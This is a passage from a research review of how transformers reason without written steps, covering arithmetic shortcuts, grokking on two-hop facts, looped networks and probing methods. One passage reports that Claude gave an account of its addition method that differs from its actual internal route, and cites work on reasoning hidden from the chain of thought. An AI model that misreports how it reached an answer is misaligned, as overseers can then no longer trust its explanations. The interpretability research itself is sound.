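On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the network did no better than random guessing, which would score about 4% because there are 23 possible answers. A quarter of the steps in the data subtract the variable, so about a third of five-step problems have no subtracted variable. Those problems account for roughly three-quarters of the network's correct answers.

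Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortcut in which the network adds up the visible numbers, each with its written sign. The shortcut works for a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b but fails if the middle equation becomes b = 3 − a, which makes the correct answer −1, or 22 modulo 23. Subtracting a variable flips the sign of everything that feeds into it, so the network has to track how the equations connect.

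The fixed-order network passed the same test. Its accuracy on seven-step problems varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even though those problems were longer than any it had trained on. The order of the test equations made little difference to the network trained on shuffled equations. This also fits the idea that that network was adding up signed numbers.

The network cannot have learned only to chain the numbers, though, because it solved 83% of three-step problems with a subtracted variable, and chaining alone would fail almost all of them. Lin and colleagues also patched a larger network, which had started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, on three-step problems. Swaps mattered only at the numbers and the output unless a variable was subtracted, in which case they also mattered at that variable. The researchers take this as confirmation that the network chains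 numbers whenever it can. But it also suggests that the network has a second method, which uses the variable's value, for short problems where chaining would fail.

### Exact methods that skip the intermediate values

Skipping the intermediate values does not in itself make a method unsound. Every equation after the first turns the previous value v into sv + t, where s is 1 or −1 and t is the new number with its sign. Two such equations combine into a third of the same form. If b = s₁a + t₁ and c = s₂b + t₂, then

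c = s₁s₂a + (s₂t₁ + t₂).

Substituting b = 3 − a into c = 4 + b gives c = 7 − a. A network could do this before it had the value of a, then put in a = 8 and get −1. It would never compute the value of b, but the method gives the right answer for any numbers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that transformers can use this trick widely. An automaton is a system with a finite number of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). Lin and colleagues' chains form an automaton with 23 states. Processing T inputs one at a time takes T steps, but a network can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes a number of layers proportional to log T. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the number of layers needed does not grow with T.

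Chains of additions and subtractions belong to the solvable class. If Sᵢ is the product of the signs s from the second equation up to the i-th, the final value is

vₙ = Sₙ(v₁ + S₂t₂ + S₃t₃ + … + Sₙtₙ).

The network needs one running count of the subtracted variables, modulo 2, to get each Sᵢ, and one sum modulo 23 to get the answer. In the example, v₁ = 8, S₂ = S₃ = −1, t₂ = 3 and t₃ = 4, so the answer is −(8 − 3 − 4) = −1.

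Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are steps. The word causes some confusion because their shortcuts are exact. This report classes them as different sound algorithms. The shortcut that Lin and colleagues describe is the formula with every Sᵢ set to 1.

Ordinary training can find good approximations to these solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. One of the automata, based on the dihedral group D₈, combines flips with shifts much as the chains do, on a smaller scale. The task was easier than Lin and colleagues' in two ways. The inputs came in order, so the networks didn't have to trace which equation depends on which, and training usually supplied the correct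 state after every input. When Liu and colleagues withheld most of those states on a harder automaton, the transformers often failed to find a good solution.

The learned solutions were also fragile. One task was to find the parity of a whole sequence, which a transformer can do by counting the ones and then converting the count to odd or even. Random training sequences of 100 bits nearly always contain around 50 ones, so the network sees few or no examples with a count of 20 or 85. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones in the test sequences, accuracy fell, mostly on counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each input instead of counting, stayed accurate.

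Tsilivis and colleagues suspect much the same of their networks on skewed sequences. Failure on unfamiliar problems is therefore weaker evidence for a crude surface rule than it first appears, because a network may have most of an exact method and lack only the part it rarely needed in training.

### Rare patterns in the training data

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made an earlier and broader case for the sceptical view. They argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to calculations that occurred in training. Some of the matches can be predicted from the problems alone. If Y is a digit of the answer and X is some part of the question, the relative information gain is

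(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The gain is 1 if X settles Y completely and 0 if X is no help. In multiplication, the last digits of the two factors settle the last digit of the product, and their first digits say a lot about its first digit. Dziri and colleagues confirmed that models learn these relations even when they get the product as a whole wrong. Bai and colleagues' answer-only network fits the same description, since it learned the outer digits of the product but never the middle ones.

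To test the matching idea directly, Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph linking every intermediate value to the values it depends on. For each value in a model's solution, they counted how often the whole calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. These calculations had appeared much more often when the model's final answer was right. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from training, 82% of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one error, so the models had not simply derived those answers from their written steps.

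This evidence applies to implicit reasoning only by analogy, because the graphs came from models that wrote out their steps. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' hidden states and acknowledge that they could establish only correlations. Frequent calculations may also be easier, for instance because they involve small numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 without written steps on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data and poor on larger ones. However, larger products also need more computation, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the poor results. GPT-2 Small's later success on nine-digit products shows that the sizes involved were not a fundamental barrier.

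Lin and colleagues' additional experiments offer a cleaner check because all the problems have five steps and only the sign pattern varies. The table below gives percentage accuracy on test equations in random order. The networks started from GPT-2 Medium's pretrained weights and were trained on increasing numbers of problem templates. The top row instead gives the share of training problems of each kind, which follows from the rule that a quarter of the steps subtract the variable.

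| | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step training problems | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 25,000 five-step templates | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| 50,000 five-step templates | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |

Only about 100 of the first 25,000 templates subtract the variable in all four places, compared with about 2,000 of the 500,000. Accuracy on these problems rose from 8% to 44% as their number grew. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, because the network still cannot track variables and calculate in sequence. The last row is hard to explain if the network merely chains visible numbers, because it would then score about 4% in every column but the first. The network seems more likely to have learned how the signs work for common patterns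 and to be still learning the rare ones.

Rarity does not explain all the results. Problems with one subtracted variable are more common than problems with none, yet the networks trained on less data did worse on them. The network trained from scratch scored 20% on problems with one subtracted variable and 92% on problems with none. Lin and colleagues' explanation is still the better one for that network.

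### Whether implicit reasoning is reasoning through shortcuts

The fixed-order network is the obvious counterexample to the title because it computed its intermediate values in sequence. Lin and colleagues broaden the word "shortcut" to include this network's reliance on a fixed layout. With the lines in order, the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous line, so the network can use the latest result without checking the variable's name.

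A network that relies on a problem's layout to find a value still uses that value. Similarly, a person who adds a column of figures from top to bottom relies on the layout but still computes every subtotal. Those who call the network's method a shortcut have a point, since it would presumably go wrong if someone shuffled the lines. But if any dependence on how problems are presented makes a method a shortcut, then almost all learned procedures would count as shortcuts, including many that write out their steps.

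The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that networks trained only on answers can learn to compute step by step when every problem has the same layout. When the layout varies, they tend to learn a rule that ignores how the equations connect, and improve on it only slowly with more data.

### Larger language models

Lin and colleagues extended their conclusion to general language models in 2025. They gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, told them to answer directly, and discarded any response that included written steps. All intermediate results were between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two. On the same kind of problem written about people's apples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and with the sentences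 in reverse order it fell from 91% to 5%.

GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, which helps rule out the explanation that these models had run out of layers. A model that computed each value in turn should do much worse on nine steps than on three. Nine steps would not be much harder for a model that added up signed numbers, because it could do the additions in parallel.

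Yu's results complicate this. In Yu's example problem, no variable is subtracted, so chaining the numbers would work in any order. Yet reversing the equations roughly halved Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on four-step problems, which pure chaining does not predict.

Newer models can do much more without written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write any reasoning. It measured each model by its time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the time horizon does not measure reasoning alone.

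OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin of error because the test suite was nearly too easy for the model. The improvement was especially clear on tasks that require steps in sequence. On one such task, following a chain of lookups, accuracy rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100%. GPT-4o's 30% is therefore not a good basis for judging what current models can do, but a high score alone is not enough to tell whether a model computes the steps, combines them in some exact way, or has become familiar with more patterns.

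In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B without written steps. It got 91% of four-digit multiplications right after seeing ten solved examples, but almost none of the problems that nest five to seven arithmetic operations. Doing well at multiplication evidently does not imply a general ability to carry out steps internally. Adding meaningless filler tokens before the answer, such as a fixed list of animals, raised models' accuracy by up to 13 points on some tasks, but made no difference for Qwen3.5-397B on the nested problems.

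### Adding two numbers by several rules at once

Language models may not follow the school method even within a single step. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, perform most of the computation.

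Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder. Many of these neurons raise the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest score even though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable type.

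They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing neurons from several types that all fit a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from types that did not fit. This is causal evidence, which the sceptical view often lacks, and it shows that the model relies on many overlapping rules. The account also fits the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had enough applicable neurons, but on average those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

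Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization. Approximate rules can combine to give an exact answer, however, so the contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than this suggests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the only possible answer is 95. This method works as long as the estimate is always close enough. Llama 3 8B's rules combine less reliably, since the model makes errors on problems within the range that Nikankin and colleagues examined. It also reads numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so these results may not carry over to models that read one digit at a time.

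When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes the method Claude actually used as a "latent shortcut", meaning a route to the answer that the model's explanation leaves out. Such a route can be reliable, but the example shows that a model's account of its method is poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

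A model could also solve a longer problem step by step, finding a, then b, then c in successive layers, while using a collection of parallel rules for each addition. Lin and colleagues' fixed-order network may even have looked up its sums from memory. There are only 1,058 ways to add or subtract two numbers modulo 23, and its training data included all of them.

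## The view that training data and architecture decide which is learned

Whether Lin and colleagues' networks computed each result in turn depended on how their training problems were laid out. A third view of implicit reasoning is that this dependence on conditions is the main thing to explain. A transformer can learn to compute intermediate values or to do without them, depending on what its training data contain, how long training lasts and whether its layers share weights. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this view. Its networks learned only from made-up facts and questions that combine two of those facts, with no written steps.

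### Single facts and two-hop facts

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of those leads to an entity chosen at random, which gives 40,000 single facts. Two facts that share an entity imply a two-hop fact:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together give (h, r₁, r₂, t).

For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The bridge entity b is Michelle. The network reads h (Barack), r₁ (wife) and r₂ (birth year), each as one token, and has to predict t (1964).

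The training data included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. For 95% of them, here called practised facts, it also included two-hop examples that combined them with each other. The remaining 2,000, called isolated facts, appeared in no combination. A new combination of two practised facts tests whether the network learned to combine facts or only memorized the combinations in its training data. A combination of two isolated facts tests whether it can combine any facts it has learned.

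The practised facts allow about 722,000 combinations, and the main training set contained 273,600 of them. A standard eight-layer transformer fitted this set after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and this accuracy became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but behaved the same way.

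The same network, trained on the same data, appears to memorize at step 14,000 and to reason several hundred thousand steps later. Conclusions about what such a network has learned therefore apply only to the point in training at which it was tested.

### What changes inside the network

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching. They took 300 two-hop questions from a training set with a somewhat larger share of two-hop facts and changed one token in each, for instance by replacing r₁ with a relation that led to a different answer. They then counted how often patching a single hidden state changed the prediction. Repeating this at many points in training showed which connections grew stronger.

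After grokking, the network works in two stages.

| Layers | At the position of r₁ | At the position of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Look up (Barack, wife) and find Michelle | Hold "born in" for later |
| 6 to 8 | No further role | Fetch Michelle from the position of r₁, look up (Michelle, born in) and find 1964 |

The network therefore computes the intermediate value that a written solution would state, and uses it. Earlier, when the network had just fitted its training data, the logit lens could already decode Michelle from layer 5 at the position of r₁, but replacing that hidden state had very little effect on the answer.

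Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, explain why the model would encode the bridge entity before the second step uses it. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state after "Barack's wife" is the same whether or not a second relation follows. Training on the single fact is therefore enough to make that state encode Michelle.

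During grokking, this hidden state's effect on the answer grew much stronger, and r₂ became easier to read from layer 5 at its own position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was building the second stage in the upper layers. Before grokking, it had most likely treated each question (h, r₁, r₂) as one item with a memorized answer.

### The storage argument

Once a network fits its training data, it has almost no errors left to correct, so any later shift towards a new method must have another cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how much each method has to store.

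A network that memorizes must store all 40,000 single facts and all 273,600 two-hop facts in the training data, a total of 313,600 items. The two-stage circuit needs the 40,000 single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of each fact that serves as a second hop. There are at most 40,000 of these copies, so the circuit stores at most 80,000 items, about a quarter as many.

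Training also applies weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights. If two methods fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of weight decay, and found that the stronger it was, the sooner the network generalized.

The argument also explains why the data mix determines how fast the change happens. The ratio φ is the number of two-hop training facts divided by the number of practised facts, which is also the average number of training examples in which a given practised fact is the second hop. When φ is 7.2, as in the main run, one copy of "Michelle was born in 1964" in the upper layers replaces about seven memorized answers, such as the birth years of Barack's wife and Malia's mother. The table shows this calculation for three of the ratios that Wang and colleagues used.

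| φ | Two-hop facts in training | Share of possible combinations | Items to memorize | Items for two stages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 80,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 80,000 |

Each increase in φ raises the amount the network must store to memorize the answers, but leaves the limit for the two-stage circuit unchanged. In the experiments, the network generalized faster when φ was higher. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so the long delay disappeared.

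Adding more entities while keeping φ fixed multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it should not affect which method the model learns. Wang and colleagues found that adding entities did not change how far generalization lagged behind fitting the training data. These results suggest that grokking depends on the proportions of the data rather than on a critical training set size, which earlier explanations had proposed.

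The argument is better at predicting which circuit the network will move toward than when it will switch. It is based on the number of facts each circuit must store, which is only a rough proxy for the weights needed to store them. By this measure, the two-stage circuit is more efficient once φ exceeds about 1.05, but at 7.2 the network still took hundreds of thousands of training steps to switch to it.

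The same reasoning explains why the network fails completely on isolated facts. No training example uses an isolated fact as a second hop, so storing a copy in the upper layers would take up weights without reducing error. Wang and colleagues checked that the lower layers still find the right bridge entity for these questions, but the upper layers have no stored fact about it to retrieve. The network has learned a sound procedure and lacks only a fact at the depth where the procedure uses it, so a score of zero alone doesn't show that it relies on a shortcut.

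### Why comparison generalizes

Wang and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on comparing two entities. They gave each of 1,000 entities one of 20 ordered values for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The network saw all 20,000 facts on their own, but only 90% also appeared in comparisons. Each question names an attribute and two entities, and the answer for age is "younger", "the same age" or "older".

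This task also needs two facts, and the network again generalized only after long training, but this time it succeeded on the isolated facts too. Patching explained this success by showing that the lower layers look up both entities' values at once, each at that entity's position, while preparing the three possible answers at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the two values and pick the answer.

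In a comparison, both lookups happen at the same depth, so one copy of each fact is enough. The network stores isolated facts in its lower layers because it has to answer questions about each one separately, and a comparison can use those same copies. The upper layers only have to encode the order of the 20 values, which the network can learn entirely from the practised facts. In a two-hop question, however, the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished, and by then the computation has passed the layers that hold the isolated facts.

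One could not have predicted this difference from the number of steps. Wang and colleagues liken the comparison circuit to the parallel methods that Liu and colleagues found for automata.

### Failure follows the second hop

Isolated facts do not always cause failure, since Ye and colleagues found that a network can learn to use one as the first hop, though never as the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), with the same 273,600 two-hop facts and 3.5 million training steps. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for their standard and looped networks.

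| First fact | Second fact | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80 | 97 |
| Practised | Isolated | About 0 | 97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | About 0 | 84 |

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues found that practice using a fact as the first hop did not teach the network to use it as the second. They removed some practised facts from every training example that used them as a second hop, but left them in examples that used them as a first hop. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts as the second hop and did as well as before on the rest.

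The network began to succeed with isolated first hops late in training. Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the network represents the bridge entity. They replaced the bridge entity's hidden state in a two-hop question with the state for the same entity taken from a different single fact. At first, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct when the replacement came from a practised fact. Later still, it also stayed correct when the replacement came from an isolated fact, at about the time when isolated first hops began to work. The network had evidently come to represent Michelle in the same way whichever fact led to her. Ye and colleagues saw this final stage when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

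Zhang and colleagues also explain why training on a fact on its own never prepares the upper layers to use it as a second hop. When the network answers (Michelle, born in), it has retrieved 1964 by layer 5, so the upper layers only pass the answer to the output. In a two-hop question, it has retrieved only Michelle by that layer, and the upper layers must look up her birth year.

Tests on single-fact and two-hop questions support this account. A fixed linear map was enough to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 for single facts, but it did much worse for two-hop questions. Another test blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. The network still answered most single-fact questions when the relation's position could no longer read the entity's position, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when the position of r₂ could no longer read the position of r₁.

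In the most telling test, Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the network by teaching the isolated facts directly to layers 6 to 8, using the hidden states that represent entities and relations at layer 5. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second hop rose substantially, even though they added no two-hop examples with isolated facts, so the network had been missing only what this training supplied.

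They say the upper layers lack an ability, since those layers map answers to outputs and do not reason over them. But the same layers look up practised facts without difficulty. It seems more exact to say, as Wang and colleagues do, that the upper layers lack particular facts. The new account would then explain why ordinary training never puts those facts there.

### Changing the data alone

If the upper layers fail because of the training data, changing that data might be enough to help. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried this with a standard eight-layer network. They added no new two-hop examples, but presented every single fact a second time with a placeholder token in front, as in (placeholder, Michelle, born in). This puts the entity in the position that r₁ has in a two-hop question, and the relation in the position of r₂.

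On a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually solved all combinations of isolated facts, while a network without the extra copies stayed near zero accuracy. Success also required the practised facts in the new format, and nothing transferred when only the isolated facts were in that format. Without any two-hop examples, the network could not combine even practised facts. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose later and was still below 100% when training ended.

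This is good evidence against the idea that standard transformers can never combine isolated facts. It is less clear how the extra copies help. The lower layers could answer the placeholder questions alone, as they do for other single facts, so the format may not force the upper layers to learn anything. Venuto and Venuto suggest that practised facts link the two-hop examples to the new format, which the isolated facts also use, but they measured only accuracy, not hidden states. The small graph is also an easy case, with only about 200 possible combinations of two isolated facts.

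### Sharing weights between layers

A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of the facts. It runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up any fact the first pass can, and 40,000 stored facts can serve both hops. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the first four layers shared their weights with the last four. With φ at 12.6, this network learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

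Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) examined the effect more closely in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Their data again had 2,000 entities, 200 relations, 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, with 5% of the single facts isolated. They trained a block of four layers and ran it once, twice, four times or eight times. When run once, the block is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed completely on isolated facts. With two loops, the network learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four loops after about 2,000. The four-loop network also took less wall-clock time, even though each pass requires more computation.

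Learning went through three stages. The network first fitted the training data while its accuracy on all new combinations stayed low. It then learned to answer new combinations of practised facts. It began to succeed on isolated facts only when it answered nearly all of those combinations correctly. A standard eight-layer network, which uses as much computation as four layers run twice, went through only the first two stages, so extra depth does not explain the third.

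The logit lens showed matching changes inside the two-loop network. In the first stage, the network predicted answers even when the lens could not reliably read the bridge entity. In the second, the lens could read the bridge entity first and the correct answer at a greater depth. In the third, the same sequence appeared for isolated facts. Patching confirmed that the answer depended on the state at the position of r₁ throughout the first loop. Kohli and colleagues later trained looped networks on much longer chains, but the two-hop results compare most clearly with earlier work because the data are nearly the same.

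The evidence conflicts on how early the bridge entity becomes readable for isolated facts. In the standard network that Kohli and colleagues trained, it became readable only from about layer 7, which they consider too late for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5, early enough for that lookup. A late bridge entity cannot fully explain the failures, because Zhang and colleagues' standard network also failed when the first fact was practised and only the second was isolated. The lower layers handle practised first hops well, so the fault in that case must lie in the second lookup.

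### Whether grokking produces the circuit

In all these accounts, the two-stage circuit appears together with long training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that the two are separate. They trained networks with shared weights at φ = 18 and counted the circuit as present whenever they could read the correct bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens.

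He and colleagues' first network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the bridge entity for questions about isolated facts, but it needed about a million steps in all to use it reliably. For a second network, the researchers added examples that paired each isolated fact used in the test with a practised one, in both roles. This network learned to answer questions that combined two isolated facts within 300,000 steps, and whenever it was right, they could read the bridge entity with the lens. It also handled new facts as well as the first network did. The researchers conclude that long training gradually connects the isolated facts to a path that already exists for practised facts, so grokking does not bring a new way of reasoning.

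A third network's only extra examples used isolated facts as second hops. Its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the researchers could not read a bridge entity with the lens when it answered correctly. The lens can miss values, so this alone would be weak evidence that the network worked differently. The evidence is stronger because of a later test, in which the researchers taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The third network memorized them but could not combine them with old ones. A late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the two-stage method.

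The conclusion about grokking is narrower than it seems. At φ = 18, the standard network of Wang and colleagues had almost perfect accuracy on new combinations of practised facts before it fitted its training data, so it did not go through a long period of memorizing first. Wang and colleagues traced how a network that has memorized its practised combinations builds a second stage, but they did so at a lower ratio and without shared weights. He and colleagues studied how isolated facts join a circuit that already exists. Both descriptions can be right about their own cases, and both groups agree that training on more combinations can make long training unnecessary.

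In the test with new facts, even the networks with a readable bridge entity could use a new fact immediately only as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but failed at the next step. This limit is unexpected under the storage argument, since the networks' shared weights should have made the fact available to both hops.

### When looping is not enough

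In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason for such failures, using a harder version of the task. They built two graphs with no entities in common, each with 500 entities and 5,000 single facts. The network saw the single facts of both graphs but two-hop examples from only one, 10,000 in total, or two for each single fact in that graph. No entity in the other graph served as a bridge during training, whereas in the earlier experiments only particular facts were isolated.

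A looped network that ran its layers twice scored 71.1% on new questions about the practised graph and 8.3% on those about the isolated one. For both graphs, the first loop found the bridge entity, and the output layer gave it a probability of almost exactly 1. But the hidden state that held the entity pointed in a different direction from the entity's input embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 for the practised graph and 0.27 for the isolated one, where 1 would mean the same direction. The layers had learned to look up facts about Michelle from her embedding, but in the second loop they received this hidden state instead.

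Fu and colleagues tested this by correcting the hidden state between the loops, without any further training. If h is the state at the position of r₁ and e is the rescaled embedding of the entity that the output layer reads from it, the corrected state is

(1 − α)h + αe.

Accuracy on the isolated graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs approached 100% with α near 0.5. The network already had both facts and the procedure for combining them, and the form of the intermediate value was the only obstacle. DiscoLoop, a design based on this result, feeds the decoded embedding back between loops alongside the hidden state. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both graphs.

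The earlier looped networks succeeded without this correction, probably because their data contained more combinations. Zhang and Chen (2026) make this point in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, after testing a plain looped network on a version of the two-graph task written as short sentences. With two or four two-hop sentences per single fact, the network almost never answered questions about the isolated graph correctly. Kohli and colleagues had used about 6.8 combinations per single fact, and Wang and colleagues had used 12.6 for their version with shared weights. Architecture and data therefore seem to partly substitute for each other.

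DiscoLoop failed on the isolated graph in the sentence format too. Zhang and Chen suggest that its second loop can copy the answer the first loop has already predicted, so training does less to reinforce the lookup. They built a family of looped networks called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary embedding. In the most reliable variant, the position that produces the answer cannot access its own earlier prediction. When trained to predict only the answer of each sentence, this variant finished with 96% to 100% accuracy on the isolated graph.

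Zhang and Chen then trained the network to predict every token, as language models do. Accuracy on the isolated graph rose to an average peak of 78%, then fell, ending between 14% and 86% across six runs. During the decline, the network still recalled all the single facts and usually found the right bridge entity, but it lost the ability to take the second step. Zhang and Chen traced much of the decline to predicting the other tokens of the two-hop sentences. Accuracy still fell when they gave the network idealized targets for the unpredictable tokens, but it stayed at 99% or above when they also removed the targets for everything except the answer in two-hop sentences.

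They do not know how those predictions disturb the second step. Their sentences follow a single template and their networks are small, so the decline may not occur in language models. But Wang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues trained their networks only on the final token of each fact, and a circuit that persists through 2 million steps of that training might be lost under the kind that language models receive.

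## Whether a value that can be read from a model was computed and used

Supporters of all three views search hidden states for intermediate values. They often disagree about what it means to find one or fail to find one, partly because they confuse four claims. A value is present in a hidden state if changing the value changes the state in a consistent way. It is readable if a probe can recover it from the state for a new problem. It is computed if the network worked it out from its inputs, and it is used if the answer depends on it at that place in the network. A value can be present but hard to read, or readable even if the network neither computed nor used it.

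In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) devised separate tests for these claims and tried them on cases where the correct answer was already known.

### When the probe does the adding

Suppose a hidden state stores two digits, a and b, as separate numbers, and the network never adds them. For 3 + 5, the state holds 3 and 5. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each number returns 8, but the addition took place in the probe. A probe that chooses among the possible sums can do the same. Suppose it gives each candidate s the score

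2s(a + b) − s².

This is a linear function of a and b, and the true sum always scores highest. For 3 + 5, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 63, 64 and 63. Such a probe would be right for every pair of digits, including pairs it wasn't trained on. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 would recover a − b just as well.

High probe accuracy therefore shows only that the state contains enough information to work out the sum. To allow for this, Merin trains the same kind of probe on copies of the inputs alone and counts only the accuracy above what that probe reaches, which is called the copy ceiling. The target is usually a remainder, such as a + b modulo 5, because a linear probe cannot get a remainder by simple addition.

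### A digit that ordinary probes miss

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that a value is absent. Merin checked this with the simplest value possible, a digit copied from the question. Merin turned GSM8K word problems into families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number, for example 240 to 249. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs. Any difference between the later hidden states within a family must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the family's average state to leave only these differences, trained a probe on them, and tested it on other kinds of question. A standard probe uses one prompt at a time.

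The table gives the percentage of digits each probe read correctly at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would score 10%. The ranges cover different layers or loops.

| Model | Minimal pairs | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 92–97 | 15–23 |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 72–92, average 79 | 14–17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75–98, average 88 | 12–14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–99, average 85 | 13–27 |

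The digit is clearly present, but the standard probe read it only 12% to 27% of the time. More training data helped, but even with about 45,000 training questions the best result was 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The digit is hard to read because it changes the state so little compared with the other differences between questions. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation within a family was only 5–7% of the variation between questions.

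This limits what we can conclude from a failed probe, mainly when the wording of the problems varies. On bare additions that differ only in their numbers, a standard probe read both numbers 96% to 100% of the time. The minimal-pair probe needs several versions of the same question, so it cannot decode a new prompt by itself.

The same experiment also weakens the evidence from successful probes. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches and varied the colour of the benches. Using minimal pairs, Merin recovered the colour at the last token 99% to 100% of the time. Every word or number that Merin varied left a trace there, so a probe that seems to find a computed value may be detecting the inputs instead.

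### Swapping addition for subtraction

Accuracy above the copy ceiling shows that the network has combined the inputs, but the combination may have little to do with the problem. When Ouro-1.4B had to add two numbers, the probe read a + b well above its copy ceiling before the answer began, but it read a − b even better, although the task didn't ask for the difference. Neural networks mix their inputs nonlinearly, and a rich enough mixture makes many functions of the inputs readable at once.

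Merin therefore wrote each problem in two versions that were identical except that one required a + b and the other a − b. If the network computes the value it needs, the sum should be easier to read from its internal state in the first version, and the difference in the second.

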